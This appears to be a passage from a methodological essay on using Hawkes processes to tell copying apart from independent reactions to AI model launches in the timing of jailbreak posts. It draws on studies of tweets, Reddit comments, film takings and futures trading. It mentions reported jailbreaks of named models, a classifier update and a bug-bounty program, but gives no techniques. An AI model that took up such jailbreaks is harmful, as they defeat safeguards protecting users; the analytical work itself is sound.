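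Data on who follows whom can help separate copying from outside interest. In *Dynamical Classes of Collective Attention in Twitter*, Lehmann, Ramasco and colleagues (2011) traced 115 hashtags with a clear peak through Twitter's follower network. Hashtags with most of their activity before the peak, such as those for Easter and the Masters golf tournament, tended to have fewer retweets than those with a symmetric peak. If early growth were a reliable sign of copying, we would expect the opposite. The hashtag for *Watchmen* had a symmetric peak on the day the film was released, and Lehmann and colleagues suggest that such peaks may mix outside interest with copying. Overall, they concluded that spread between users played only a minor part in the popularity of hashtags.

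Their list also includes some technology launches, which resemble AI model releases more than films do. Activity around these launches didn't follow one pattern. The hashtag for the test version of Apple's Safari 4 browser peaked suddenly and then tailed off, while the one for Mr. Tweet, a new service for finding people on Twitter, was most active before its peak.

The decline after a release is as ambiguous as the rise before it. Escobar and Sornette (2015), in *Dynamical Signatures of Collective Quality Grading in a Social Activity*, treated film openings as outside shocks followed by chains of recommendations. They estimated $n$ for 3,469 films from how slowly weekly takings fell after the peak. Most estimates were between 0 and 0.8, and films with higher audience ratings tended to have a higher $n$.

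Escobar and Sornette assume that the delay between a cause and a cinema visit has the same time constant for every film, about 1.75 days, so they attribute any slower decline to recommendations. For a film whose takings halve every week, their formula gives $n = 0.49$. It would give the same value without any recommendations if people who saw the advertising went at different times, so that their visits halved every week. Escobar and Sornette also looked at films that peaked late and found that takings up to the peak, adjusted for the number of cinemas, rose with $1/(1-n)$, as the model predicts. That supports their interpretation, although a better film might both fill more seats and fade more slowly for other reasons, such as good reviews.

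Oka, Hashimoto and Ikegami (2014), in *Self-organization on social media*, extended the burst-shape method to 3,000 Japanese keywords on Twitter. They concluded that bursts caused by outside events cannot always be distinguished from bursts caused by copying, because people retweet news of outside events, and apparently copy-driven bursts also respond to such events. Both effects also occur around model launches.

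### Launches in the summer of 2026

Even the release date needs care, because a model can be released in stages. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in *Kimi K3* (2026) that its model of that name was available immediately on the company's own services, and that the full weights would follow by 27 July. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it on their own computers.) Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) dates the launch to 16 July and notes that developers could not inspect or modify the model themselves until the weights came out.

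One model therefore had two release dates, 11 days apart, and they probably mattered to somewhat different people. Just under two days before the second date, a countdown page, Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026), showed 230 people waiting.

Nobody can test a jailbreak on a model before getting access to it, so posts with working jailbreaks for a new model should not build up before its first release the way film searches do. General jailbreak traffic might build up if people collect old prompts to try on launch day. For Kimi K3, posts about the hosted version could also have increased as 27 July approached. A Hawkes model that allowed growth before a peak only through copying would wrongly attribute that increase to copying.

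Posts by the account Pliny the Liberator are weaker evidence that jailbreaks follow releases than they first appear. The account made its claim about Claude Fable 5 shortly after that model launched on 9 June. Kimi K3 launched the next month, as did Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI released on 8 July, according to Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026). Pliny reportedly posted jailbreaks for both, but no company or established news outlet appears to have confirmed when, so we can't calculate the delays.

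Even with exact dates, the pattern would be less informative than it seems. A jailbreak for a named model has to come after that model's release, whatever caused it. Launches were also frequent that summer. Counting Fable 5's launch and relaunch, Grok 4.5 and both dates for Kimi K3, 33 of the 53 days from 9 June to 31 July fell on a launch date or in the six days after one. A post on a randomly chosen day would therefore have had a 62% chance of looking like a response to a launch, even without counting other companies' models.

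One account's habits are also weak evidence about everyone else's. Someone known for breaking new models has a reputation to keep up, and so a reason to try each one quickly, but most people who post jailbreaks don't. News coverage adds a further bias, because a jailbreak claim is more newsworthy just after a major launch than in a quiet month. And if Pliny reacted to every launch while hundreds of readers copied the resulting posts, the surge would come almost entirely from copying, even though Pliny's own posts were driven purely by launches. To estimate the size of the pulse, we would need to count the people who posted independently after each launch.

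### When jailbreaks cause releases

All three formulas treat the release date $T$ as given. That is reasonable for a launch planned months ahead, but companies also update models because someone has jailbroken them. For example, Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Amazon's research report, not a public jailbreak post, prompted that update, but a widely shared post could plausibly have the same effect.

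If posts cause updates, the updates need a rate of their own:

$$\lambda_U(t) = \nu + m\sum_{t_i<t} h_U(t-t_i)$$

Here $\nu$ is the rate of updates that would happen anyway, $m$ is the average number of updates that one post causes, and $h_U$ describes the delay. Suppose one update follows for every 50 posts, so that $m = 0.02$, and each update directly prompts 20 new posts. Each post then leads to an average of 0.4 further posts through updates. If direct copying adds another 0.5, each post leads to 0.9 others, and the average chain has 10 posts. An analysis that took the update dates as given would correctly estimate $n = 0.5$, but it would put the average chain at only two posts. It would also count the posts directly prompted by updates as outside-driven, even though earlier posts caused many of those updates.

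Reverse causation can also make a release seem to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a company updates its model after a day with ten jailbreak posts, on a forum where $n = 0.8$. Those ten posts lead to about 40 follow-ups on average, most of them after the update, even if nobody reacts to the update itself. Someone simply comparing the following week with an ordinary one would attribute the extra posts to the update. A Hawkes model can avoid that mistake, but only if its kernel is right. If the kernel fades too quickly, the fitted model will attribute some of the late follow-ups to the pulse.

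The suspension of Fable 5 would distort an estimate in the other direction. People could no longer try new prompts on the model, so posts about it probably dropped. A fit that left out the suspension would therefore show a short pulse with little copying.

The relaunch's effect is also hard to isolate, because Anthropic announced a program for potential cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws to companies. The program gave people a new reason to look for jailbreaks and a private place to send them, so the number of jailbreaks found could rise while the number of public posts fell.

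Launch dates that a company fixes in advance are safer to use than the dates of updates. On the day Kimi K3 first became available, Moonshot AI promised to release its weights by 27 July, so jailbreak posts about K3 can't have determined that deadline. A serious enough jailbreak might still have delayed the release.

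## When posting times alone can separate the two causes

Many outside influences on posting have no clear date, so an analyst may have to estimate both the whole background curve $\mu(t)$ and the branching ratio $n$ from the posting times. Researchers have done this with some success for tweets and Reddit comments. It is less likely to work for jailbreak posts, mainly because people may take about as long to copy a jailbreak as they take to lose interest in a new model.

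### Estimating the background and copying together

Ordinary maximum likelihood fails if the background can take any shape, because the best-fitting background is a row of narrow spikes, one at each post, which leaves no posts to attribute to copying. Holding the background constant causes the opposite error, because the fit then attributes every change in the rate to copying, which inflates $n$.

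Koyama and Shinomoto (2020), in *The statistical physics of discovering exogenous and endogenous factors*, take a middle course and assume that the background changes smoothly. They start by giving every possible background curve a probability, which is lower for curves with steep slopes:

$$p_\gamma(\mu) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\int_0^T \left(\frac{d\mu}{dt}\right)^2 dt\right)$$

The parameter $\gamma$ sets how much the background rate varies over time. Over $t$ days the rate typically changes by about $\gamma\sqrt{t}$ posts a day, so with $\gamma = 0.5$ it changes by about one post a day over four days. With $\gamma = 0$ it is constant.

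For each combination of $n$ and $\gamma$, the method then calculates how probable the observed posting times are, averaged over all possible background curves. This average is the marginal likelihood:

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_N \mid n,\gamma) = \int p(t_1,\dots,t_N \mid \mu, n)\; p_\gamma(\mu)\; D\mu$$

The averaging penalises unnecessary flexibility. A large $\gamma$ spreads the probability over many jagged curves, most of which fit the record badly, so the average is low unless fitting the record requires a jagged curve. The method picks the $n$ and $\gamma$ with the highest marginal likelihood, then finds the most probable background curve for those values.

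Either number can come out as zero, so there are four possible verdicts.

| Estimated background | Estimated $n$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Constant ($\gamma = 0$) | 0 | Neither |
| Changing ($\gamma > 0$) | 0 | Outside only |
| Constant ($\gamma = 0$) | Above 0 | Copying only |
| Changing ($\gamma > 0$) | Above 0 | Both |

A "copying only" result still includes background posts, since somebody has to start each chain, but the method found no sign that their rate changed. A "neither" result means that the posts look like independent arrivals at a constant rate.

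The smoothness assumption fits launches badly. If $\gamma = 0.5$, a rise of 10 posts per day from one day to the next is 20 times the typical daily change. A larger $\gamma$ would allow for the jump, but it applies to the whole record, so the background could then also follow chance clusters of posts in quiet months.

A background that changes in steps avoids this problem. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) compares four explanations of a burst: a temporary change in $n$, in the background, in both, or in neither. The changing-background and changing-$n$ models have the same number of parameters and the same time resolution, so neither can fit better just by being more flexible. The same comparison could test whether a launch raised the background or $n$, although interest that fades gradually over a week is only roughly a step.

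### Tests on tweets and Reddit comments

Twitter and Reddit label many posts as responses to earlier posts, so researchers can give a method only the posting times and compare its results with the labels.

Fujita, Medvedev and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying exogenous and endogenous activity in social media*, did this with an earlier version of the method. They collected 13,365,114 tweets with the hashtag #bitcoin from January to late August 2017 and showed results for three one-week samples. The estimated outside activity was close to the rate of original tweets and stayed low during large peaks in total tweets, which were mainly retweets. The method therefore separated original tweets from retweets reasonably well without using labels for either.

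In their model, each tweet multiplies the rate of further tweets instead of adding to it, so the model is not quite a Hawkes process. Ten tweets within a minute therefore have a much larger combined effect than ten tweets spread over an hour. The model's copying strength is also not a branching ratio, so the study provides no value of $n$ to compare with others.

Fujita and colleagues assumed in advance that retweeting has a time scale of 60 seconds. That choice may not matter much for detecting copying. In simulated data with a true time scale of 300 seconds, their method still found both causes when they assumed anything from 10 to 600 seconds.

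Koyama and Shinomoto applied their own method, which uses a Hawkes process, to discussion of the coronavirus on the Reddit forum r/worldnews. Their data covered a month in early 2020 and contained 223,545 comments on 5,341 submissions. They analysed the data a week at a time and estimated the average delay as well as $n$.

| Week in 2020 | Estimated $n$ | Average delay before a follow-up |
|---|---|---|
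| 29 January to 5 February | 0.84 | 1,644 seconds (27 minutes) |
| 7 to 14 February | 0.81 | 2,456 seconds (41 minutes) |

As a check, they compared the estimated background with the rate of first comments, meaning those made directly on a submission, not in reply to another comment. The two curves agreed well. They also combined $n$ and the delay from one week with the actual first comments of the next week, and simulated the total number of comments 1,000 times. The real totals fitted the simulations well. This second test is less demanding than it sounds, because the simulation was given the times of the first comments. A rule that multiplied the number of first comments by five or six might have done nearly as well.

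The first comments are also only a partial check on whether $n$ is right. Koyama and Shinomoto treat them as outside-driven because real-world events probably prompted them, but each one is also a response to a submission. If we count submissions as events and every comment as a response, as the r/ireland study did, responses make up 98% of this record. The estimates of 0.84 and 0.81 are therefore reasonable only if first comments count as outside-driven.

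Original tweets have a similar weakness, since people can respond to a tweet without retweeting it. The problem is worse for jailbreak posts, because someone who copies a prompt may well paste it into a new post, which the platform would label as original.

### How much the background has to change

Even a correct model can miss real changes in the background if they are too small. Koyama and Shinomoto derived a limit for the case in which outside interest changes much more slowly than people copy. Their method returns a constant background if

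$$\frac{\sigma^2 \tau_b}{\mu} < \frac{1}{2(1-n)}$$

$\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the background rate, and $\tau_b$ is roughly how long each rise or fall in that rate lasts. Below the limit, an estimate of these changes would probably be less accurate than assuming a constant rate.

Suppose two forums both have $n = 0.5$, so the threshold on the right-hand side is 1. On both, the background varies by half its average, and each rise or fall lasts about five days. The only difference is that one forum is ten times as busy.

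| | Busy forum | Quiet forum |
|---|---|---|
| Average background, $\mu$ | 2 posts a day | 0.2 posts a day |
| Standard deviation, $\sigma$ | 1 post a day | 0.1 posts a day |
| Duration of changes, $\tau_b$ | 5 days | 5 days |
| $\sigma^2\tau_b/\mu$ | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Changes detectable? | Yes | No |

A longer record of the quiet forum would not help, because the formula already assumes a long record. Combining ten such forums would help if interest rose and fell together on all of them, because the combined record would have the same background rate as the busy forum.

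More copying makes the changes harder to detect, because chains of copies add random bunching. At $n = 0.8$ the threshold rises to 2.5, which puts the busy forum exactly at the limit. At $n = 0.9$ it is 5, and the method would miss the changes on both forums.

If outside interest changes slowly enough, the method can miss the change and still estimate $n$ nearly correctly. A "copying only" result may then be right about the copying, but it is weak evidence that outside interest was constant.

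Leaving copying out of the model causes a different error. Koyama and Shinomoto also analysed a method that fits only a varying background. If the true background is constant and there is copying, the fitted background wrongly varies when $n$ is above about 0.29. Below that value, the fitted rate is constant and the copying goes undetected. So large swings in the rate of jailbreak posts fitted by a varying-rate model don't show that outside events caused them.

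These limits assume that the analyst knows how quickly people copy. If the assumed delay is too long, the method tends towards "outside only". If it is too short, the estimate of $n$ is too low, and it falls almost to zero when the assumed delay is extremely short. Fujita and colleagues got a more reassuring result, but they tested only whether the method could detect both causes in one simulated example.

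The delay can be estimated from the data if there are enough posts. The bitcoin record averaged roughly 40 tweets a minute and the coronavirus record about five comments a minute, but with $n = 0.5$, the quiet forum above would have only one post every two and a half days. *A new method for augmenting short time series* (2026), which applies a Hawkes process to episodes of pain in sickle cell disease, shows that fast and slow kernels with the same branching ratio fit sparse records almost equally well if the effect of one event usually fades before the next occurs. The quiet forum's record might therefore give no useful estimate of how quickly people copy.

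Another difficulty arises when $n$ is close to 1 and the kernel has a long tail, as it might if people return to old prompts months later. *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality* (2026) finds that a record can then reveal the background rate without revealing how far $n$ is below 1, even if the shape of the kernel is known. That gap determines the average size of a chain, so an analyst could know how often new chains start and still have little idea how large they get.

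### When interest changes as fast as people copy

The method separates the two causes by speed, treating quick bursts of posts as copying and slow changes in the posting rate as background. Retweets take about a minute and Reddit comments about half an hour, while public interest in bitcoin or a virus can rise and fall over days. The separation fails as the two speeds get closer. Koyama and Shinomoto analyzed the case where both causes are present and the analyst knows the true copying delay.

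| Speed of changes in outside interest | What the method finds |
|---|---|
| Much slower than copying | Both causes, if the changes are large enough |
| Somewhat slower than copying | Both causes, in fewer cases |
| Same as copying | "Copying only" |
| Faster than copying | Possibly "outside only" |

The third row is the most worrying one for jailbreak posts. Suppose nobody on the busy forum copies anyone, and the background varies as before, with changes that last about five days. An analyst who assumes that copies also take five days on average would get a positive $n$. Their approximation for a constant background implies

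$$\hat n \approx \frac{s}{1+s}, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma^2\tau_b}{\mu}$$

where $\hat n$ is the estimated branching ratio. With $s = 2.5$ it is about 0.71, although the true value is zero. The method would have allowed the background to vary, but it would still have preferred copying as the explanation.

The average delay before a copy also understates how long copying lasts, because copies lead to further copies. With an exponential kernel and an average delay of $\tau$, the extra posts that follow a single post die away with a time constant of $\tau/(1-n)$. If $\tau$ is one day and $n = 0.8$, the time constant is five days. For the two weeks of coronavirus comments, it is about three hours in one and three and a half hours in the other, much closer to the daily cycle of Reddit traffic than the average delay of half an hour.

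This makes a launch especially hard to interpret. In the invented launch week, $n = 0.8$ and 12 direct reactions lead to an average of 48 follow-ups. If all 12 reactions come immediately and copies take a day on average, the rate of follow-ups fades with a time constant of five days. If instead nobody copies, but an average of 48 slower people react to the launch independently at a rate that fades in the same way, the expected number of posts is the same at every moment. The average shape of the surge therefore cannot separate the two explanations.

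Individual surges would still vary more in size with copying, because a few early posts might start long chains or none at all. The total would average 60 posts with a standard deviation of about 35, compared with about seven without copying. The difference would be clear if the same launch could be repeated many times.

*Posterior concentration in spatio-temporal Hawkes processes* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, showing that both the background and the kernel can be identified from independent repetitions of the same process. But real launches are not repetitions of one process. A flagship model attracts more interest than a minor update, so post totals would vary a lot even if nobody copied.

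Whether jailbreak posts fall into this difficult range depends on how long people take to copy a jailbreak and how long interest in a new model lasts, and nobody seems to have measured either. Reposting a jailbreak could easily take days, since a person may have to find the prompt, try it and adapt it, and the move from one platform to another can take weeks. Interest in a new model may also last for days, as interest in new films did on Wikipedia. If both guesses are right, posting times from a single surge will be weak evidence of its cause. If most copies appear within an hour or two, separating the causes on a busy forum is much more realistic.

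### Measuring the outside cause

An analyst who can measure the outside cause doesn't have to infer it from slow changes in the posting rate. *Quantification of Interdependent Emotion Dynamics in Online Interactions* (Luo, Sornette and Lera, 2024) measures it for the live chats that run beside YouTube videos. Viewers may respond to the video or to each other, and the subtitles record what was said in the video and when.

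The latest version of the study, from November 2025, covers 92,412 chat messages from 397 videos totalling 780 hours. A language model trained for the study labelled messages and subtitles as joy, surprise, anger, disgust, fear or sadness. The Hawkes process had three sources of emotional messages: a constant spontaneous rate, the emotions in the subtitles, and earlier emotional messages in the chat.

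When several types of event prompt each other, the spectral radius takes the place of $n$. Luo and colleagues estimated it at 0.80, which gives an average cluster of five messages. Earlier messages accounted for about 75% of the rate of joyful messages, but only about half the rate of surprised ones. That difference is plausible, since surprise usually requires a new event.

According to the abstract, other people in the chat influence emotions up to four times as strongly as the video does. The study's main results don't support that figure. The typical ratio of chat-driven to outside-driven activity ranges from 1.1 for surprise to 3.1 for joy, and outside-driven activity includes spontaneous messages as well as those prompted by the video. Four is closer to the ratio of spontaneous messages to video-prompted ones. For joy, the two ratios together imply that the subtitles directly prompted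 only about 5% of messages.

That small share makes the estimate of copying less reliable. A goal in a football match can make hundreds of viewers write at once, even if the subtitles contain no emotional words. The model has no varying outside source to explain that reaction, so it would probably count many of those messages as responses to each other. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that subtitles leave out pictures and tone of voice, so their value of 0.80 may be too high.

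The study shows that measuring an outside influence can help separate it from copying when it acts faster than copying. Luo and colleagues assumed that the effect of a subtitle peaks after two seconds and that half of it occurs within ten seconds. Halving or doubling these times barely changed the results. The estimated time scales for responses to other messages were much longer, from 2.4 minutes for joy to 4.8 minutes for anger. Because the model included the time of each subtitle, it could estimate the reaction in the first few seconds separately from later bunching.

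A release date could serve the same purpose as a subtitle, but it would be less informative. A jailbreak record covers fewer launches than a video has subtitles. Independent reactions to a launch may also be spread over the same days as the copies, whereas reactions to a subtitle come within seconds. Even with the release date known, the shape of the pulse of reactions is still unknown.

A continuous measure of outside interest would supply that missing shape. *Hawkes process with a diffusion-driven baseline* (Sadeler Perrin, Bonnet and colleagues, 2025) studies a model whose background depends on an outside quantity that varies randomly over time. It proves that, under certain conditions, maximum likelihood recovers the correct background and copying parameters as the record gets longer. The result doesn't require the outside quantity to change more slowly than people copy.

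The proof relies on a difference in how the two contributions change over time. The outside quantity follows a diffusion, a continuous path that stays jagged however closely we look at it. The effect of past posts jumps at each new post and declines smoothly in between. If we divide a day into ever shorter steps and add up the squared changes, the total for a smooth decline shrinks towards zero. For example, a steady fall from 1 to 0 gives 0.01 with 100 steps and 0.001 with 1,000. The total for a diffusion approaches a positive number instead, so neither contribution can exactly reproduce the other.

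This result applies only if the analyst observes the outside quantity itself. It doesn't show that we can recover a hidden, randomly varying background from posting times. The model also assumes that the outside quantity influences the posts but not the reverse.

An index of web searches for a new model, an obvious candidate for jailbreak posts, meets these conditions only roughly. A daily index can't show jaggedness within the day, although it could still show how long interest lasted. Searches, like news coverage, may also be partly a response to the posts.

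## Why a fit can find copying that never happened

If the analyst assumes a constant background rate, a Hawkes model counts independent reactions to a launch as copies. The estimated branching ratio can then be close to 1 even when no post prompted another.

### Fourteen years of independent events

Filimonov and Sornette demonstrated this with data from the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract on US shares. They counted how often its price changed on each trading day from 1998 to 2012. They then simulated price changes that arrived independently, at a constant rate within each day that matched the real average for that day. No simulated change triggered any other, so the true $n$ was 0. They joined the simulated days into two-month periods and fitted a Hawkes process with a constant background to each.

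The estimates of $n$ were around 1 for almost the whole 14 years. Days with shortened trading raised the estimates, because activity on them was extremely low. Without those days, the estimates still stayed above 0.8 and were close to 1 after 2007. In another version of the test, the simulated events did trigger each other, with a true $n$ of 0.3, but the estimate often exceeded 1.

The usual check, which rescales time and tests for leftover bunching, did not reject these fits. This is probably because a kernel with a long tail can keep the fitted rate high through a run of busy days and low through a run of quiet ones, which leaves little bunching to detect.

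The background rate doesn't have to change dramatically to inflate the estimate. Filimonov and Sornette also joined pairs of simulated records that both had $n = 0.5$ but different background rates. A 40% difference in background rate raised the estimated $n$ to 0.9, and a 60% difference raised it to 1. The rate of jailbreak posting probably varies much more than that around a launch.

A change in $n$ itself causes a similar error. In one test, joining a record with $n = 0.5$ to one with $n = 0.3$ gave an estimate of 0.8, higher than either true value. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* reports that one brief episode with $n = 1.35$ can push the estimate for a whole record to just below 1. A week of intense copying after a launch could therefore make copying in ordinary months look much stronger than it is.

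Imprecise timestamps can also create apparent copying. Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events at about seven a second, grouped them into one-second packages, as a stock exchange might, and then scattered each package over one millisecond. The fit gave $n = 0.86$. If a jailbreak record gives only the date of each post, placing all of a day's posts within one hour would be the same mistake. Spreading them over the whole day avoids it but loses any information about copying within the day.

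Long gaps distort the estimate of $n$ mainly when the kernel decays slowly. With a power-law kernel and a true $n$ of 0.7, Filimonov and Sornette replaced 1% of the gaps between events with gaps twice as long as the longest one in the record. The estimate rose to about 0.98. With an exponential kernel, it barely changed. A forum that goes offline for a few weeks could leave such gaps.

### Twelve launches and no copying

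We can work out the size of the error for a simple forum with a shortcut from *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (Hardiman and Bouchaud, 2014), which uses only the number of posts in each of many equal time windows. The dispersion ratio is the variance of these counts divided by their mean. It is 1 when posts arrive independently at a constant rate. Copying raises it, because posts then trigger further posts.

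If the windows are much longer than the chains, nearly every chain falls within one window. The count is then the sum of a Poisson-distributed number of chains, each with a random size $S$. For such a sum, the dispersion ratio is the mean of $S^2$ divided by the mean of $S$. In a Hawkes process these are $1/(1-n)^3$ and $1/(1-n)$, so

$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{(1-n)^2}, \qquad n = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{variance}}}$$

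With $n = 0.8$, for example, the dispersion ratio is 25.

Now suppose that companies release 12 models a year. Each release brings 10 jailbreak posts a day for five days, and on all other days the forum gets 0.5 posts a day. Nobody copies anyone, so $n = 0$. We divide the year into 73 five-day windows, with each burst filling exactly one. Twelve windows then have an expected count of 50 posts, and the other 61 have an expected count of 2.5:

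$$\text{mean} = \frac{12 \times 50 + 61 \times 2.5}{73} \approx 10.3$$

$$\text{variance} \approx 10.3 + \frac{12\,(50-10.3)^2 + 61\,(2.5-10.3)^2}{73} \approx 320$$

The first part of the variance is the ordinary randomness of independent arrivals. The second part, which is about 30 times as large, comes from the difference between launch windows and quiet ones. The dispersion ratio is about 31, and the formula gives

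$$n \approx 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{31}} \approx 0.82$$

If this were the share of copies, more than 600 of the year's roughly 750 posts would have been copies, but none were.

The result depends on the length of the windows and the timing of the launches. The table compares this forum with the earlier invented one, where $n$ really is 0.8 and copies take a day on average. Both forums get about two posts a day.

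| Window | Estimated $n$ with real copying (true value 0.8) | Estimated $n$ without copying, one launch every month | Estimated $n$ without copying, 12 launches a year at random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 5 days | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 1 month | 0.78 | 0 | 0.83 |

In the shorter windows, the forum without copying gets a *higher* estimate than the forum with it. Monthly windows correct the error if every month has exactly one launch, because the monthly totals then vary only by chance. If launches come at random times, the estimate is wrong at every window length. A launch and the independent reactions to it form a cluster of posts, just as an original post and its copies do, and we can't tell from the counts alone which kind of cluster we have.

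Hardiman and Bouchaud's formula needs long windows, because short ones split chains and make $n$ look too small. But longer windows also include more of the slow changes in outside interest. Hardiman and Bouchaud acknowledge that with very long windows they are treating slow variation in the rate as part of the Hawkes process. For price changes in the same futures contract in 2010, their estimate of $n$ approached 1 as the windows grew. They add that this conclusion holds only if a Hawkes process describes the market exactly.

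One remedy could be to remove swings with outside causes before applying the formula. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) applies it to monthly bankruptcy counts, both in their original form and with economic cycles longer than a year removed. That makes sense if bankruptcies trigger each other much faster than the economy changes. But bursts of posts after a model launch may last only days, so a filter that removed them would probably remove much of the copying too.

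Knowing the release dates helps more. If we compare the 12 launch windows only with each other, their counts vary no more than chance would predict, and the estimate falls to about 0. This works only because every launch in the example attracts the same interest. If half the launches brought 80 posts on average and the other half 20, the mean would still be 50, but the variance would be 950, and the formula would give $n = 0.77$. So we would also need to know how much interest each launch attracted.

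### Errors that hide copying

Some errors make the fit underestimate copying. Suppose copies on the copying forum took a month on average instead of a day, and the record covered three months. About a quarter of the posts in the record would then be direct copies of posts made before it began, and the fit would count them as background.

*A new method for augmenting short time series* corrects for this by adding a term to the rate for the influence of unseen earlier events:

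$$(\gamma - \mu)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the rate at the start of the record and $\mu$ is the constant background. The correction adds only one parameter to estimate, $\gamma$, but it assumes that the influence of the missing posts fades exponentially.

At the other end of the record, some follow-ups to the last posts go uncounted because they arrive after the record stops. The likelihood formula can correctly account for them only if the kernel is right. Slow kernels make both problems worse. For one power-law kernel with parameter values typical of earlier work on financial markets, Filimonov and Sornette calculated that 5% of an event's direct follow-ups would arrive more than 480 trading days later.

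Records can also miss events outside the area they cover. Reinhart and Greenhouse simulated crimes on a small map over two years, with each crime triggering 0.5 others on average. Some of the triggered crimes fell outside the map, and the average estimate was only 0.34. It rose to 0.47 when they used the outer strip of the map and the last 30 days only as context. For jailbreaks, posts on platforms missing from the record would be like the crimes outside the map.

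A background that is too flexible also hides copying. Filimonov and Sornette warn that $n$ falls close to 0 if the assumed background resembles the total rate of events. A pulse for each release could cause this error if its height and length are free, because it could then match the average shape of a whole surge.

It therefore makes sense to report estimates of $n$ for several backgrounds, from constant to very flexible. If the estimates are similar, the choice of background matters little, but if they range from 0.1 to 0.8, we can't tell from the data how much copying there was. The true value could still lie outside the range of estimates, since all the fits would share any errors in the kernel or the record.

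Short records can also hide copying because a few dozen events may not justify the extra parameters of a Hawkes model. In the sickle cell study, a Poisson process scored better than a Hawkes process for 28 of 39 patients when each was analysed alone. When patients with similar records were pooled, the Hawkes process scored better for 36 of them. An analyst could pool small jailbreak forums in the same way, but according to the study, pooling records from different processes can give misleading support for a model. For example, if the forums have different background rates, the fit could attribute the extra posts in busier forums to copying.

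### How much copying, and how fast

The speed of copying is often harder to estimate than its amount. With an exponential kernel, each post raises the rate by $n/\tau$, and this increase fades with time constant $\tau$. If $n = 0.8$ and copies take a day on average, a post initially raises the rate by 0.8 posts a day. If they take four hours, it raises the rate by 4.8 posts a day, but the effect fades six times as fast. Either way, each post has 0.8 direct follow-ups on average.

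A sparse record may not be enough to separate these two cases, partly because once most follow-ups have had time to appear, the expected total number of posts depends almost entirely on the background and $n$, and hardly on $\tau$.

The sickle cell study shows how little we can learn about $\tau$ from such a record. For six simulated events with a true $n$ of 0.9, the log-likelihood changed by only about 0.8 across a wide range of jump sizes, as long as the decay rate changed with them to keep $n$ at 0.9. The best of these combinations of jump size and decay rate therefore made the data only about twice as probable as the worst.

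*Bayesian estimation of decay parameters in Hawkes processes* finds a related problem in simulations with 100 records of the same process. The likelihood had a wide, noisy optimum as a function of the decay rate, and the true rate did not always fit best. Estimates varied even more when there were few records or when an outside shock had changed the process. The study recommends reporting a range of plausible values with their probabilities instead of a single number.

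Because of this uncertainty, two fits with the same $n$ could lead a moderator to opposite conclusions about whether deleting posts is worthwhile. A takedown the next morning could prevent most copies if copying takes a week, but it prevents few if half of all copies appear within three hours.

Very slow copying makes $n$ itself uncertain. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) explains that if part of the kernel extends beyond the length of the record, slow follow-ups look almost the same as background arrivals. A more flexible kernel doesn't solve this, because attributing events to its slow parts instead of the background hardly changes the fit. Old jailbreak prompts that return after months could cause this problem.

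The estimate of $n$ also depends on the kernel's shape. Filimonov and Sornette compared two power-law kernels with the same long tail but different shapes at short delays. When they fitted one to data simulated from the other, they overestimated $n$ by about 0.2 or more whenever the true value was above 0.3. When they swapped the two kernels, they underestimated it by at most about 0.07. Estimating the shape from the data would avoid having to choose one, but *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* says that such methods typically need about 100,000 events, and Shen and colleagues' whole collection had only 1,405 jailbreak prompts.

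### Similar people reacting to the same news

Longer records and better kernels don't help if people post at similar times because they have something in common. The argument for jailbreak posts has four premises:

1. People join a jailbreak forum because they already like testing the limits of new models.
2. News of a release reaches most of them within the same few days.
3. Some react within hours and others take days, so their posts are spread out.
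4. The record doesn't show how interested each person was or when they heard the news.

These premises are enough for an early post to predict later ones even if nobody read it. The second and third premises may fail for a minor update that few people notice, but they seem very plausible for a major launch. Knowing the release date weakens the fourth premise but doesn't remove it, because we still don't know how quickly people would have reacted on their own.

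In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) prove a more general version for social networks. They start with the question parents ask children, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might jump because his friend Joey did. He might also jump because he enjoys taking risks, which is why he and Joey became friends, or because the bridge is collapsing. Restraining Joey would keep Ian from jumping only in the first case.

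Similar people tend to form ties, which is called homophily. Shalizi and Thomas assume that an unrecorded trait, such as a taste for risk, affects both whom people befriend and what they do. Suppose Ian and Joey are friends. Joey's past behaviour is evidence about his own trait and, because friends tend to be alike, about Ian's. Since Ian's trait affects what he does, Joey's behaviour helps to predict Ian's even if Joey has no influence on him. Without further assumptions, no amount of observational data can distinguish influence from homophily.

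*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes homophily from shared surroundings, where connected people are exposed to the same outside events. A jailbreak forum has both problems, because its members resemble each other and follow the same model launches.

If Reddit posts predict Discord posts better than the reverse, that does not prove that people are copying from Reddit to Discord either. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people, in which each person named one friend and nobody influenced anyone. If such an asymmetry were reliable evidence of influence, the difference between the two directions should have been positive in about half the networks, but it was positive in about 77%.

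*Common Signals, Spurious Cross-Excitation, and Identification in Multivariate Hawkes Processes* (2026) produces the same illusion with a Hawkes model. It simulates two streams of events that never influence each other. Both follow one outside signal that switches between high and low, but the second responds after a short delay. When the swings in the signal were fairly large, the fitted model estimated that each event in the first stream directly triggered about 0.64 events in the second. This estimate comes from only eight simulated records, but it is close to the paper's theoretical prediction of 0.65. Similarly, if Reddit users tend to hear about launches a few hours before Discord users, a fit could find copying from Reddit to Discord even if there was none.

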